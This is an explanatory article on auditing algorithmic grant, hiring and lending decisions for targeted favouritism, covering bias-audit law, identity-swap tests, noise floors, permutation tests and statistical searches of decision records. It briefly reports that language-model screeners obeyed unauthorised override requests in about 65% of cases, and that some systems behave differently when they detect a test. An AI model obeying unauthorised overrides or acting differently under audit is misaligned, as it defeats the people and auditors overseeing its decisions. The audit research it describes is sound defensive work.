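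An honest threshold can also give opposite results to similar applicants. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and the programme approves everyone with at least 50, about 4,000 applicants will be within a point of the threshold, and many will closely resemble someone on the other side. The auditor can set those files aside and look for approved companies that closely resemble ones refused with scores well below 50. That may well find the family if someone altered the model or the exception list. If someone altered the input records instead, the family's companies will resemble legitimately approved ones unless the auditor measures similarity using other evidence, such as tax records.

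### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City requires group metrics by law. Under Local Law 144 of 2021, employers that use automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotion must have an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection issued the detailed rule, which took effect on 5 July 2023, according to its *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*.

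DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the calculations. If the tool selects candidates, the auditor computes the share selected in each category and divides it by the share in the most selected category. If the tool gives scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each category that scored above the median of the whole sample. The auditor must do this for sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. The rule sets no minimum ratio and does not require the auditor to check whether the tool chose the best candidates.

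In one of the rule's worked examples, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men and 555 of 1,181 women, which gives women an impact ratio of 0.979. If the tool had also selected three unqualified men who were friends of a manager, the ratio would have been 0.975. If a scoring tool instead raises a friend's score from just above the median to the highest in the sample, every ratio stays the same, because the friend was already above the median. An employer who interviews only the top five would then interview the friend.

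Other parts of the rule dilute or exclude individual decisions. An audit can pool data from several employers that use the same tool. The ratios leave out anyone whose sex or race is unknown, which was 250 people in the same example. Auditors may also exclude a category with less than 2% of the data. This makes statistical sense because one decision can noticeably change a small group's ratio. In the example, the tool selected seven of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.789. One more selection, honest or not, would have raised it to 0.90. All of this assumes that the auditor receives the tool's real results.

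Enforcement has been weak. The New York State Comptroller called it "ineffective" in a December 2025 review covering July 2023 to June 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had checked 32 published audits and found one problem, whereas the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. Many employers may not publish an audit. *Applied and Filtered* cites a 2024 study by Wright and colleagues in which 5% of 391 employers had posted one, though some may not have been using a tool the law covers.

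DCWP accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money, more staff and a new data analysis division, and that algorithmic decision-making is among its priorities. Federal policy may be moving the other way. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports a June 2026 federal memo arguing that enforcement based on unequal group outcomes contradicts Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination. The city's rule contains its own formulas, so the audit requirement does not depend on the federal position. Stricter enforcement would probably produce more and better audits, but they would still compare categories of people.

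### What group metrics are for

Defenders of these metrics can fairly say that nobody designed them to find a favoured family. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes Local Law 144 as an effort to combat discrimination in hiring, and comparing groups is a sensible way to look for that. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) describes an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted future spending instead of medical need, and the health system had spent less on Black patients than on others who were equally ill. A closer measure of need would have raised the share of Black patients selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. Someone reading individual files could easily have missed that pattern, because each score was a reasonable prediction of cost.

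Such findings sometimes lead to changes. Narayanan (2025) mentions in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that Amazon scrapped a CV-screening tool with a gender bias and that UK police changed a risk tool over concerns that it flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods. Aggregate metrics can also be used to calculate the minimum number of decisions affected by a large alteration. If the grant programme's accuracy fell by half a percentage point on the same 200,000 files, at least 1,000 decisions must have changed.

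A good result on a metric becomes misleading when a company treats it as proof of something the metric doesn't measure. Narayanan regards fairness metrics as at best diagnostics, and he notes that sellers of hiring software advertise passed bias audits to their customers. As far as he knows, none of these sellers has let independent auditors test whether its product predicts job performance. Outsiders have occasionally tested such tools anyway. In one case, they needed only two versions of one video interview to find that software from the company Retorio gave the same candidate a much higher score when a bookshelf was digitally added to the background.

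## Changing the identity and comparing the decisions

An identity-swap test is like the bookshelf test, but changes the applicant's identity instead of a video's background. The auditor takes a grant application, replaces the company's name and details with another company's, and submits both versions. If the applicant's identity is not among the published criteria, both versions should get the same result. Unlike a group metric, this test can check whether the system favours a single company.

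### Correspondence studies of employers

The method comes from correspondence studies of hiring, in which researchers send employers fictitious applications that differ in one characteristic and count the replies. The best-known of these, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004), tested whether a name that suggests the applicant's race affects the chance of an interview.

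"Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?" used real CVs from job sites, with the names and contact details removed. To disguise them further, the researchers used Boston CVs in Chicago and Chicago CVs in Boston, replacing schools and employers with similar ones in the new city. They took racially distinctive first names from Massachusetts birth records and dropped those, such as Maurice, that people in a street survey did not associate with the intended race. They then answered more than 1,300 job advertisements, usually sending each employer two CVs with White-sounding names and two with African-American-sounding names. Of the 4,870 CVs sent, 9.65% of those with White-sounding names received callbacks, compared with 6.45% of those with African-American-sounding names.

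A single advertisement revealed very little. In 83% of cases, no applicant got a callback. Employers favoured the White-sounding names in 8.4% of cases and the African-American-sounding names in 3.5%, so a researcher who looked at only one employer could have drawn the opposite conclusion.

In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent 83,643 applications to about 11,000 entry-level jobs at 108 large companies to find out which companies discriminated. They aimed to send each company 1,000 applications. Distinctively Black names reduced the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points on average, but the gap varied widely between companies. They identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, using a method that limits the expected share of companies wrongly identified to 5%, or about one of the 23.

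Both studies used names as interchangeable signs of a group. Kline and colleagues found no detectable effect of particular first names among applicants of the same race and sex. They also never sent one company two applications under the same name, so if a company had secretly favoured one person, their experiment would have recorded at most one unexpected phone call.

An auditor looking for narrow favouritism needs to put the same name on many files and compare the decisions with those for many other names. This is much easier with software than with people. Cen and Alur point out in *AI Auditing and the Access Question* that testing a firm's human recruiters this way would mean gathering them all and handing them a stack of applications, whereas an auditor can query an AI system repeatedly.

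### Running the test

The auditor first chooses the files that will carry the different identities, say 50 past applications from companies with no connection to the suspected beneficiary. Files that scored somewhat below the threshold are the most useful, because a strong application would succeed under any name. A few hopeless applications are also worth including, because a system with an exception list would approve even those.

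The auditor next needs one or more candidate beneficiaries and a set of control identities. The controls should be real companies similar to the candidates in size, age, sector and region. Invented companies can give misleading results when the system uses a language model, because the model's training data may include information about a real candidate but will contain nothing about an invented one.

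The auditor then replaces every field that identifies the applicant. In the grant programme, that means the company's name, registration and tax numbers, directors, address, bank account, phone number and e-mail address, along with the same details in the attached accounts, letterheads and file properties. Turnover, staff numbers and the project description stay the same.

The auditor runs each version through the system and records the numerical score as well as the decision. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) compared six ways of asking language models to assess 210 CVs. Numerical scores generally reflected differences in qualifications better than pass/fail judgments did, and when a model compared two CVs, its choice depended on which one came first. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), which swapped names in hiring, lending and medical triage, found that the test format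 can matter as much as the demographic differences under study. The auditor should therefore present files exactly as the programme does.

The system also has to stay the same during the test. The recruitment software company Talenteria (2026) says it releases a new version of its software about once a month, and at one point it moved from OpenAI's GPT-4 generation of models to GPT-5. If the auditor submits the candidate and control cases in random order, an unannounced update will affect both about equally.

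A test result may be worthless if it comes from a different set-up from the one in use. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested 24 configurations of 17 models on the same medical cases. The share of responses recommending a high opioid dose for the same reference patient ranged from 6% to 93% across configurations. A test that finds no favouritism in a supplier's demonstration copy is therefore weak evidence about the copy that decides grants.

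### The noise floor

The noise floor is how much a system's output varies when the same file is resubmitted unchanged. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* shows how large it can be. In early 2026 the campaign group tested two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria. According to Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026), staff created ten identical listings for each of two jobs and applied repeatedly with the same CV. On Manatal, identical submissions of one CV received match scores of 55% and 78%. On Talenteria, identical applications for a legal job scored on both sides of a rejection threshold of 6 out of 10.

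If the auditor had put different names on the two Manatal submissions, the 23-point difference would have looked like strong evidence of favouritism. Talenteria replied that some variability is expected, that human reviewers also vary, and that its product had changed since the test. Even if all of that is true, an auditor still has to measure the variation in the system under test.

Other systems are more consistent. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that when a fast version of ChatGPT repeatedly rated a CV for a finance job, its scores averaged 91.8 with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, although reliability differed greatly between models. For yes-or-no decisions, the noise floor is the share of answers that change when the same file is resubmitted. Young and Matthews cite a study by Bellibatlu and colleagues that measured floors of 2.5% to 23.7% across six models in a clinical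 task. At those rates, an auditor who swapped the names on 1,000 files would see between 25 and 237 decisions change even if the names had no effect.

In *Bias in the Tails* (2026), Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues studied nearly a million CV summaries written by language models. They compared summaries of the same CV under different names, and also from repeated runs under the same name. Only variation between names beyond the variation between repeated runs could come from the names. They ran each version twice even with settings meant to remove randomness, because the same input can still produce different text.

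Averaging reduces the noise. If one file's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of σ, and the auditor submits m files r times under each of two identities, the standard error of the difference between the two average scores is:

standard error = σ × √(2 / (m × r))

Suppose σ is 5 points out of 100. If one file is submitted once under each identity, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points, too large to detect a 2-point advantage for the family. With 50 files submitted four times each under each identity, the standard error falls to 0.5 points, and the same advantage is easy to detect. Differences in quality between files don't affect the comparison because both identities use the same 50.

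Comparing the new scores with the programme's stored ones can easily mislead an auditor, because some files were refused by chance and will pass on a second attempt under any name. If the auditor puts the family's name on 200 refused files and 15 are approved, the auditor can't tell whether the name made a difference without also resubmitting the files under their original names.

Noise also limits what a test can prove when it finds no favouritism. In their first study, Young and Matthews found no differences between patient groups that remained significant after statistical correction, but the study's opioid results could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points. A useful audit report states the smallest advantage the test would probably have detected.

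### Ranking one company among many

A difference well above the noise floor may still not be due to targeted favouritism. A language model might consistently rate a company higher because its name sounds like a hospital's. Nghiem and colleagues describe a "symmetric instability", in which the evaluative language for identical content changes with the name, but no group has a consistent advantage. The auditor therefore has to check whether the candidate does better than other companies would on the same files.

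A permutation test answers this with very few assumptions. The auditor scores the files under the candidate's identity and under N matched control identities, averages the scores for each, and ranks the N + 1 averages. If the candidate is no different from the controls, it is equally likely to come anywhere in the ranking. The p-value, the probability of a rank at least this high by luck, is:

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the candidate) / (N + 1)

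With N controls, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(N + 1), which occurs when the candidate beats every control. For 20 controls, this is 1/21, or about 0.048. Cen and Alur compare the starting assumption in such tests to a legal presumption, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to overturn it. Here the auditor presumes that the company gets no special treatment, and 20 controls are just enough to reject that presumption at the usual 5% level.

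More files make each average more precise, but they can't reduce the smallest possible p-value. If the model happens to score an honest company's name higher than the names of 20 controls, that company will come first whether the test uses 50 files or 5,000. Only more controls can show how unusual that higher score is.

The number of controls matters most when the auditor has many suspects. Testing 500 innocent companies at the 5% level would produce about 25 false accusations. To keep the chance of any false accusation to 5%, the auditor can divide 0.05 by the number of suspects and accuse a company only if its p-value is at or below the result.

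| Candidates tested | Required p-value | Controls needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 19 |
| 20 | 0.0025 | 399 |
| 500 | 0.0001 | 9,999 |

If all 500 candidates can share the same 9,999 controls, a test on 50 files requires about 525,000 scores. A conventional scoring model can produce these quickly, but a language model at one cent per score would cost about $5,250, before any repeat runs. Finding 9,999 real companies that resemble the candidates may be harder than paying for the scores.

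An auditor who can tolerate a few false leads may need fewer controls. Kline and colleagues limited the share of accusations that are false, rather than the chance of making any false accusation. If all twenty of the family's companies beat every control, a standard procedure of this kind would flag them with 499 controls. Flagging a single favoured company among the 500 would still take 9,999.

The size of the advantage can also help. If 20 controls each average between 48 and 52 points and the candidate averages 90, few auditors would test another 9,979 controls before drawing a conclusion. But calculating a precise probability for that gap requires assuming how often names the system doesn't favour produce extreme scores, and Nghiem and colleagues found that the effects of names were concentrated in the extremes.

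Some published permutation tests look only for differences across a whole set of identities. *Identity or Prompt Noise?* (2026), for example, assigned hundreds of identities to language models that were writing computer code, then shuffled the results between identities within each task 1,000 times to test whether results differed across identities by more than chance would produce. The paper states that this does not test whether any named identity benefits.

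### Rescoring old files with the names removed

An auditor who has no suspects can run a related check by masking the identities in all past files, scoring the files again and looking for decisions that change. This is similar to a blind audition. Bertrand and Mullainathan mention research by Goldin and Rouse on how orchestras treated women before and after adopting blind auditions.

In a conventional scoring model, the same record always produces the same score, so any change must come from the masked fields. If a line in the code approves twenty company numbers, masking them will turn those approvals into refusals. Approvals that depended on identity for a legitimate reason, such as a published exemption for a named hospital, will also become refusals, and the auditor can check those against the rulebook.

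A language model makes the search harder because its decisions can change when it is rerun on the same input. If 2.5% of the programme's 200,000 decisions change on any rerun, about 5,000 will change by chance after masking. Roughly half of those will go from approval to refusal, so the family's twenty decisions will be mixed in with about 2,500 others.

The auditor can separate the family's files from the others by submitting both versions of each file another five times. The family's files should pass every time with the name and fail every time without it. A file for which identity makes no difference has at most a one in 1,024 chance of showing that pattern, which it reaches when approval and refusal are equally likely on each run. Only two or three of the 2,500 are therefore likely to remain by chance. This assumes that the family's files are too weak to pass without help and that the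 runs are independent.

Masking can itself affect scores, because a language model may treat an application from "Company A" as incomplete. Replacing each identity with that of a randomly chosen comparable company avoids this problem. The check covers only the files in the archive, so it will miss favouritism towards a company that has not yet applied.

### Choosing whom to test

An auditor who tests the wrong companies will not detect the favouritism, and picking companies at random is as unlikely to find the family as reading files at random.

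A better list starts with the people who could have altered the system: the programme's data scientists, database administrators and managers, the officials who can override decisions, and the supplier's engineers. Their conflict-of-interest declarations should name relatives, outside jobs and investments. The auditor looks up these names in company ownership registers, adds other companies with the same owners or directors, and compares the resulting names with the list of applicants.

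A dishonest employee can leave a name off a declaration, a register may show a nominee instead of the real owner, and friends may not appear in either. In the Hot Lotto case, declarations of family interests might have led to Eddie Tipton's brother, but investigators found his friend Robert Rhodes through phone contacts. An auditor can widen the search by looking for shared addresses and bank accounts, though each addition increases the number of controls needed. When the register shows that one family owns twenty companies, the auditor can reduce the number of controls by treating the companies as a single candidate and averaging their scores.

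Automated searches offer some help. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes one in which a language model creates variations of files to test whether particular concepts affect another model's decisions. In one check on hiring, the measured advantage for female applicants ranged from 0.7 to 2.4 percentage points, depending on the wording of the variations. Such a search might discover that a system favours a certain type of company, but it is unlikely to test one family's name unless someone adds that name to the list of concepts to test.

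### Clues that survive the swap

Changing the name on an application may not remove every sign of the applicant's identity. If an altered system recognises the family by its postal address or bank account, an application with a new name and the old address will still succeed, and the auditor may wrongly conclude that identity doesn't matter. Young and Matthews cite research on 14.8 million prompts by Tonneau and colleagues, in which different cues for the same group changed models' responses in only partly overlapping ways.

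The auditor starts by changing every identifying field at once. If the result changes, the auditor can put the fields back one at a time to see which one restores the advantage. The advantage may depend on a combination of fields, such as a name together with an address. To find such a combination, the auditor starts from the full identity and removes one field at a time, because removing any part of the combination will end the advantage.

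Writing style is harder to replace. Young and Matthews also cite work showing that nine language models could infer demographic identity from the prose of CVs without names. A consultant who writes all of the family's applications could give them an equally recognisable style. The auditor can have one tool rewrite the project description in every file, and then check that the facts have stayed the same.

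Rewriting only the family's files could change their scores for reasons unrelated to the family's identity. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) found that the choice of writing tool can affect scores independently of a candidate's quality. Privacy International found that CVs written by ChatGPT scored higher than human-written ones on both platforms, even when a ChatGPT CV had a placeholder where the degree should have been. Talenteria attributed the higher scores to matching terms from the job description. Every version in the comparison, including the controls, therefore has to go through the same rewriting.

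### Deserved advantages and implausible files

A real company may deserve a higher score because of its record. Suppose the grant rules give points for completing earlier projects on time, and the system looks up each applicant's history by company number. Putting a reliable builder's number on another applicant's file will then raise the score, as it should.

To allow for this, the auditor runs the test twice. In the first run, the system uses the original file's history, so only the name and other identifying details change. Any advantage that remains cannot come from the company's record. In the second run, the system looks up the new company's history as usual. If the family gains nothing in the first run and eight points in the second, the auditor should check the returned entries against project files. The entries may describe real achievements, or someone may have planted them.

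Some swaps produce files that make no sense. A bakery's name on a hospital's application, or a company founded in 2024 with accounts from 2015, may fail a validity check or cause a language model to make errors. A poor score would then not show how the system normally treats the bakery. The auditor can avoid most such cases by matching companies on sector, age and size, and by adjusting minor details, much as Bertrand and Mullainathan did when they moved CVs between cities. The auditor can also mix some altered files with genuine ones and ask an experienced caseworker to pick out the fakes. Controls help too, because their swapped files should be about as odd as the candidate's.

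### Alterations outside the tested interface

A swap test can detect an alteration only if the test file passes through the altered part of the system. Auditors often get a test interface that accepts a file and returns the model's score. If the family's advantage comes from an exception list applied after scoring, every version of the file will receive the same score and the test won't detect the advantage. Barach also notes that a changed decision in such a test shows an influence within the model, not a cause in the outside world.

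In *A cross-domain framework for auditing algorithms*, Harpenau, Abbasi and Wiewiorra (2025) advise researchers who collect data through a platform's programming interface to check it against what the platform displays, unless they have reason to trust that the two agree. A grant auditor can do the same with a sample of past decisions. A better approach is to submit test applications through the ordinary form, follow them to the stored outcome and cancel them before payment. The programme's managers have to authorise this, but as few other people as possible should know which files are tests. Some systems also behave differently when they detect a test.

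Comparing scores alone can miss differences in how a platform treats candidates at later steps. Privacy International applied through the platforms' normal application pages and followed its candidates into the employer's folders. On Talenteria, several applications for a technical job received the same score of 2.83, well below the rejection threshold, yet the platform rejected two of them but not others. Privacy International thought this might be a technical fault.

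Permissions need a separate test. Roy and colleagues had unauthorised users ask a CV-screening system to override its decision. The language models complied in about 65% of cases under the weakest arrangement, and in 1% when the prompt clearly stated who could authorise exceptions. An identity-swap test without such requests would have given the same result under both arrangements.

Changing the identity on a test file usually won't reveal favouritism that depends on human intervention. If an official approves the family's applications by hand, a test file will benefit only if that official sees it and believes it is genuine. A clerk who raises the family's turnover figures after each real submission will have no reason to edit a test file that the family never mentioned. In both cases the auditor has to examine what happened to the family's real applications.

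## Searching decision records for improbable winners

The grant programme's archive contains every decision, including the family's twenty approvals. An auditor can search it without a suspect in mind, by looking for applicants who succeed more often than the quality of their applications would predict. Unlike an identity-swap test, this search covers real applications, including any that an official approved by hand.

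### Expected success and surprise

The auditor first builds a reference model, a separate model that estimates the probability that each application deserved approval. It should rely on information that the programme's staff can't change, such as tax filings and the company register. Its training data could come from outside experts who regrade a few thousand randomly chosen past applications without seeing the applicants' names or the original decisions. The auditor then tests the estimates on other regraded applications. The experts should have approved about a fifth of those with an estimated probability of 0.2.

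The surprise in a single decision, which statisticians call a residual, is:

surprise = y − p

Here y is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, and p is the reference model's estimate. Approving a file with an estimate of 0.2 gives a surprise of 0.8, and refusing it gives −0.2. One surprising approval is weak evidence of favouritism, because every model gets some files wrong. The auditor therefore adds up the surprises for each company, director, owner, address, bank account and handling official. If the system shows no favouritism and the estimates are sound, most of these totals should be fairly close to zero.

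Someone with hundreds of applications can reach a large total by luck, so the auditor also calculates how often luck alone would produce at least as many approvals, given the estimates. The auditor ranks the groups by this probability and sends the most improbable ones to human investigators, who read the files.

Suppose the reference model gives each of the family's twenty companies a 0.2 chance of approval, and all twenty are approved. No single approval stands out, but the model predicts only four for the group, and the probability of all twenty is 0.2^20, or about one in 10^14. Even after testing a billion groups, the auditor could rule out luck, provided that the model's errors on the twenty files are independent. If all twenty companies used the same consultant and the model underestimates the approval chances of applications written in that consultant's style, the true probability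 is much higher.

### How often luck produces a remarkable record

Most suspicious records are less extreme. Take a company that applies 12 times with a 0.2 chance each time, and wins nine. The binomial formula gives the probability of nine or more wins:

P = Σ C(12, k) × 0.2^k × 0.8^(12−k), for k = 9 to 12, ≈ 0.00006

The company's record is weaker evidence of favouritism than it looks, because the auditor found the company by searching. If 5,000 repeat applicants had similar records of applying, the expected number winning at least nine times by luck would be about 0.3. Roughly one in four programmes without favouritism would therefore contain such a company.

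The auditor can allow for the search with the Bonferroni correction, dividing the 0.05 threshold by the number of applicants, just as an identity-swap test divides it by the number of suspects. With 5,000 applicants, the threshold is 0.00001. The company with nine wins doesn't meet it, but a company with ten wins would, at 0.0000045. Also grouping applicants by address or bank account adds more records to test, which lowers the threshold further.

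That may be too strict for a search that only leads to someone reading a file. The auditor can instead limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flags that are false, as Kline and colleagues did with employers. To keep it to 10%, the auditor sorts the 5,000 probabilities from smallest to largest and compares the one in position i with a limit of i × 0.1 / 5,000. The auditor then flags every record up to the last one whose probability is at or below its limit. The limit for the fourth position is 0.00008, so the company with nine wins would be flagged if three other applicants had even more improbable records, but not if its record were the only unusual one.

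Neither method gives the probability that a flagged company is innocent, which also depends on how common favouritism is. Suppose one programme in ten contains a favoured company with a record this extreme. A search of ten programmes would flag that company and about three lucky ones, so only about a quarter of the flagged companies would be favoured.

Small errors in the reference model can matter more than the choice of threshold. If the company's true chance of winning each application was 0.3 instead of 0.2, the probability of nine or more wins rises from 0.00006 to 0.0017. If the model were equally wrong for all 5,000 applicants, about eight would have such a record by luck.

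### Draws of jurors and judges

A random draw avoids most of this difficulty, because its rules state what everyone's chance should be. At the Sofia City Court, one juror sat in 24 of 27 criminal cases heard by the court's deputy chair. The journalists at Bivol put the odds at one in about 1.2 × 10^54. The following calculation reproduces their figure:

P = C(27, 24) × (1/250)^24 × (249/250)^3 ≈ 8 × 10^−55

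The calculation assumes that the juror had a one in 250 chance in each case, as in a single draw from a pool of 250, and that the draws were independent. The result would be improbable even if the chance were much higher. With two jurors per case and a pool of only 50, the odds would still be about one in 10^30. Even a juror with a 50% chance in every case would sit in 24 or more cases only about once in 41,000 times.

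The assumption of independence matters more, because if the court had kept the same juror for a group of linked cases, the 27 cases would represent far fewer draws. Bivol called its calculation indisputable proof of gross manipulation. It reports that an inspection by the Supreme Judicial Council confirmed its evidence, but that the council took no further action. The calculation is very strong evidence against independent draws with equal chances, but it can't show who intervened or whether any defendant benefited.

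The search is much harder when the draw has complicated rules, as it does at Brazil's Supreme Court. Marcondes, Peixoto and Stern (2019), in *Assessing randomness in case assignment*, studied 628,819 cases that the court assigned to its 11 judicial seats between February 2008 and July 2017. An equal split would give each seat about 9.1%, but one seat received 13.4%. Some seats were vacant for months, and the court's president takes no part in the draw, so the researchers built a statistical model that allowed for unavailable seats. They also ran a version that accounted for how many cases of each type a seat had received since 2001. In that version, the chances were unequal for 13 of the 14 case types, even after a Bonferroni correction.

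With so many cases, though, even a tiny departure from equal chances is statistically significant, and Marcondes and colleagues judged the differences too small to matter in practice for most types of case. The larger differences may have had ordinary causes. The court sends related cases to the judge already handling the matter and says it considers each judge's workload, but the data included neither factor. The court also keeps its assignment algorithm secret. The researchers concluded that they could not call the process biased, and that no analysis of past totals could show whether a particular case had been assigned fairly.

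That last point is a serious limitation, because much of the public interest was in a few corruption cases from the Car Wash investigation. Steering one of those cases to a chosen judge would have changed one assignment in more than 600,000.

### Lottery winners with unknown numbers of tickets

The odds of each lottery ticket are public, but nobody knows how many tickets a frequent winner bought. Lawrence Mower, a reporter at the Palm Beach Post, obtained a list of more than a million Florida Lottery prizes worth at least $600 and found that ten people had each claimed more than 80. He asked three mathematicians whether luck alone could explain those people's wins.

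The number of prizes a person had won could not alone show whether the wins were improbable. In *Some People Have All the Luck*, Arratia, Garibaldi and colleagues (2015) calculated that a compulsive gambler who started with $175,000, roughly the price of a Florida house, and kept betting the winnings could expect about 202 prizes in one game. They therefore calculated the least that each person could plausibly have spent.

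One man had claimed 252 prizes, including 57 in a game in which a $1 ticket wins with a probability of one in 10,000. If he bought n tickets, the probability of at least 57 wins is:

D(n) = Σ C(n, k) × 0.0001^k × 0.9999^(n−k), for k = 57 to n

Arratia and colleagues then made a very generous allowance for the search by supposing that all 19 million people in Florida had bought n tickets each. They looked for the smallest n at which D(n) reached 5 × 10^−14, because multiplying that probability by 19 million gives at most a one in a million chance that anybody would win 57 times. The smallest n was about 174,000 tickets. When they included many of his scratch-card prizes, the minimum spending rose to at least $2 million. Eight of the ten people were implausibly lucky by this standard, unless they had very large sums to gamble.

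The man with the most prizes, 570, was one of the two exceptions. He placed large bets on single numbers, and the lottery recorded a winning $200 bet as 200 separate prizes. A sample of his tickets suggested that he had won only about six times. If he had spent all his after-tax winnings on such bets, he would have had about a one in 625 chance of doing so well, which the researchers considered plausible luck. An auditor of the grant programme could similarly overcount approvals. If a company submits one proposal in 12 regional versions and a single evaluator grades the shared text, the 12 approvals are closer to one decision than to 12 separate ones.

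Mower's reporting explained many of the improbable records. Some claimants admitted buying winning tickets, a crime in Florida, from people who didn't want to claim the prizes, for instance because the state would deduct unpaid child support. *Some People Have All the Luck . . . Or Do They?* (2015), a follow-up by the same team, reports that 52 shops lost the right to sell lottery tickets and police arrested six clerks. The calculations had correctly shown that something was wrong, but the schemes Mower uncovered did not involve tampering with the draws. An auditor who took the list as evidence of altered lottery software would have started by investigating the wrong thing.

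A second, independent clue can narrow down the explanation. Fu, Prothero and Hannig (2022), in *Algorithm for detection of illegal discounting in North Carolina Education Lottery*, reasoned that habitual players buy most of their tickets at a few favourite shops, whereas someone who buys winning tickets from strangers will have prizes from many shops. They measured this spread with entropy:

E = −Σ q × log(q)

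Here q is the share of a person's prizes that came from each shop. E is zero if all the prizes came from one shop and rises as the prizes spread more evenly over more shops. Among 197,930 winners, Fu and colleagues picked out nine with both high entropy and large estimated losses. They then simulated each player's purchases 60,000 times, with a Bonferroni correction for the 4,320 players whose prizes were widely spread. If they had bought all their own tickets, six of the nine would have lost at least $157,000 even near the lucky end of the simulations. The researchers had no confirmed cases to compare with, so their results don't show how often such a flag is right.

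The grant programme could apply the same measure to the officials who handle applications. If the programme assigns files at random, a company's applications should be spread over many officials. Low entropy would be suspicious because it would mean one official kept getting that company's files.

### Loans that went bad

Nobody publishes the correct chance of success for loans and grants, but later outcomes can partly substitute for it. If a bank lends to some borrowers on easier terms than others, the favoured borrowers should default more often. Economists call this comparison an outcome test.

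Khwaja and Mian (2005), in *Do Lenders Favor Politically Connected Firms?*, applied this idea to domestic bank lending to 93,316 firms in Pakistan between 1996 and 2002. They classed a firm as politically connected if a director's full name matched that of a candidate in the 1993 or 1997 elections. Connected firms borrowed about 45% more than comparable firms, and their default rate was 6.2 percentage points higher, against a base of 14.8%.

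Higher defaults alone would be weak evidence of favouritism. Suppose a bank approves every loan with a risk of default below 20%. If connected firms have risks around 15% and others around 5%, connected firms will default three times as often even though the bank applied the same rule to everyone. Khwaja and Mian therefore compared government banks, whose senior managers the government appoints, with private banks. Connected firms defaulted about 11 percentage points more often than others at government banks, but there was hardly any difference at private banks.

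They also looked at firms that borrowed from both kinds of bank, which removes fixed differences between firms. In this comparison, the extra default at government banks fell to 1.4 percentage points and was no longer statistically significant. The researchers had expected this, because a firm can't easily default on one bank while repaying another. But government banks still favoured these firms with larger loans, by 29% relative to private banks. This preference appeared only at government banks meant to run for profit, not at those with a social mission. It therefore fits poorly with another explanation the researchers considered, that government banks were deliberately supporting risky projects with social benefits.

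The connected firms were 23% of all borrowers, so this is favouritism toward a broad class, which averages over thousands of firms could reveal. A small group can still stand out if enough of its projects fail. If 10% of funded grant projects normally fail, the probability that nine or more of the family's twenty would fail by chance is again about 0.00006. The auditor has to wait for the projects to end and check who certifies their completion, because an official who helped the family get the money could report its failed projects as successes.

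The Pakistani data contained only firms that had received loans. Investigators can't use such records to identify a strong applicant whom the bank turned away in favour of a connected one, because nobody knows how the refused applicant would have performed. A reference model that predicts repayment can also be trained only on approved files, so its estimates for the weakest applications may be little better than guesses. Having experts regrade a random sample of refused files can supply some of the missing information, although they can judge only whether a project deserved money, not whether it would have succeeded.

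### Near ties in procurement

In public tenders, another way to deal with unknown merit is to compare bidders who almost tied. Competition authorities use such comparisons to look for bid rigging, in which competing firms secretly agree who will win. Bid rigging can raise prices by 20% or more, according to the UK government's *Rigged bids, real costs* (2026). The buyer is usually the victim, so most bid rigging isn't narrow favouritism, but detecting either means recognising winners chosen in advance.

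*Collusion in Public Procurement* (Chassang and Kawai, 2025) describes auctions in Japan in which firms had to bid again if every offer exceeded a secret price limit. When the two lowest first-round bids were almost equal, the lowest bidder stayed lowest in the second round more than 95% of the time, although the runner-up should have had about an even chance of overtaking it. The second- and third-lowest bidders swapped places about half the time, as one would expect if neither was trying to win.

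Near ties also help separate deserved repeat success from favouritism. A firm that already holds a contract may keep winning because it knows the work or has a depot nearby, so a long run of wins is poor evidence of favouritism. But Chassang and Kawai point out that under competition, current holders should be about equally common among narrow winners and narrow losers. This was true of school milk auctions in most of Ohio in the 1980s. Around Cincinnati, where dairies had agreed to let each other keep their existing school districts, roughly three-quarters or more of narrow winners had held the contract before, compared with about a fifth of narrow losers.

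The grant programme has about 2,000 applications within a point above its threshold and another 2,000 within a point below. Companies linked to the programme's employees should be about equally common on both sides. If 12 such companies scored just above the threshold and none just below, chance alone would produce that split only about once in 4,096 times. This comparison doesn't need a reference model. But it detects only favouritism that raises a score to just above the threshold, so it would miss a company whose score someone raised from 35 to 80.

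*Measuring Competition in Public Procurement* (Halvorson, 2026), a guide to bid-rigging screens for US agencies, recommends combining three kinds of evidence: price patterns, which firms keep bidding together, and how suppliers win, lose or decline to bid over time. Contracting officers and auditors usually review one procurement at a time, and each file can look compliant on its own. Using data that agencies already held, the US Department of Transportation's Inspector General found signs of deliberately losing bids in at least a third of the highway contracts examined. The practitioners behind the guide mostly attributed the lack of such checks to scattered data and unclear responsibility rather than to technology.

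### Hidden owners and one-off winners

Grouping records works only if the auditor can tell which ones belong together. If some of the family's ownership is missing from the company register, the evidence weakens quickly. The table assumes a 0.2 chance per company and a search of 5,000 groups of the same size.

| Family companies the auditor links | Probability that all were approved by luck | Lucky groups expected among 5,000 |
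|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.008 | 40 |
| 5 | 0.0003 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 0.000003 | 0.01 |

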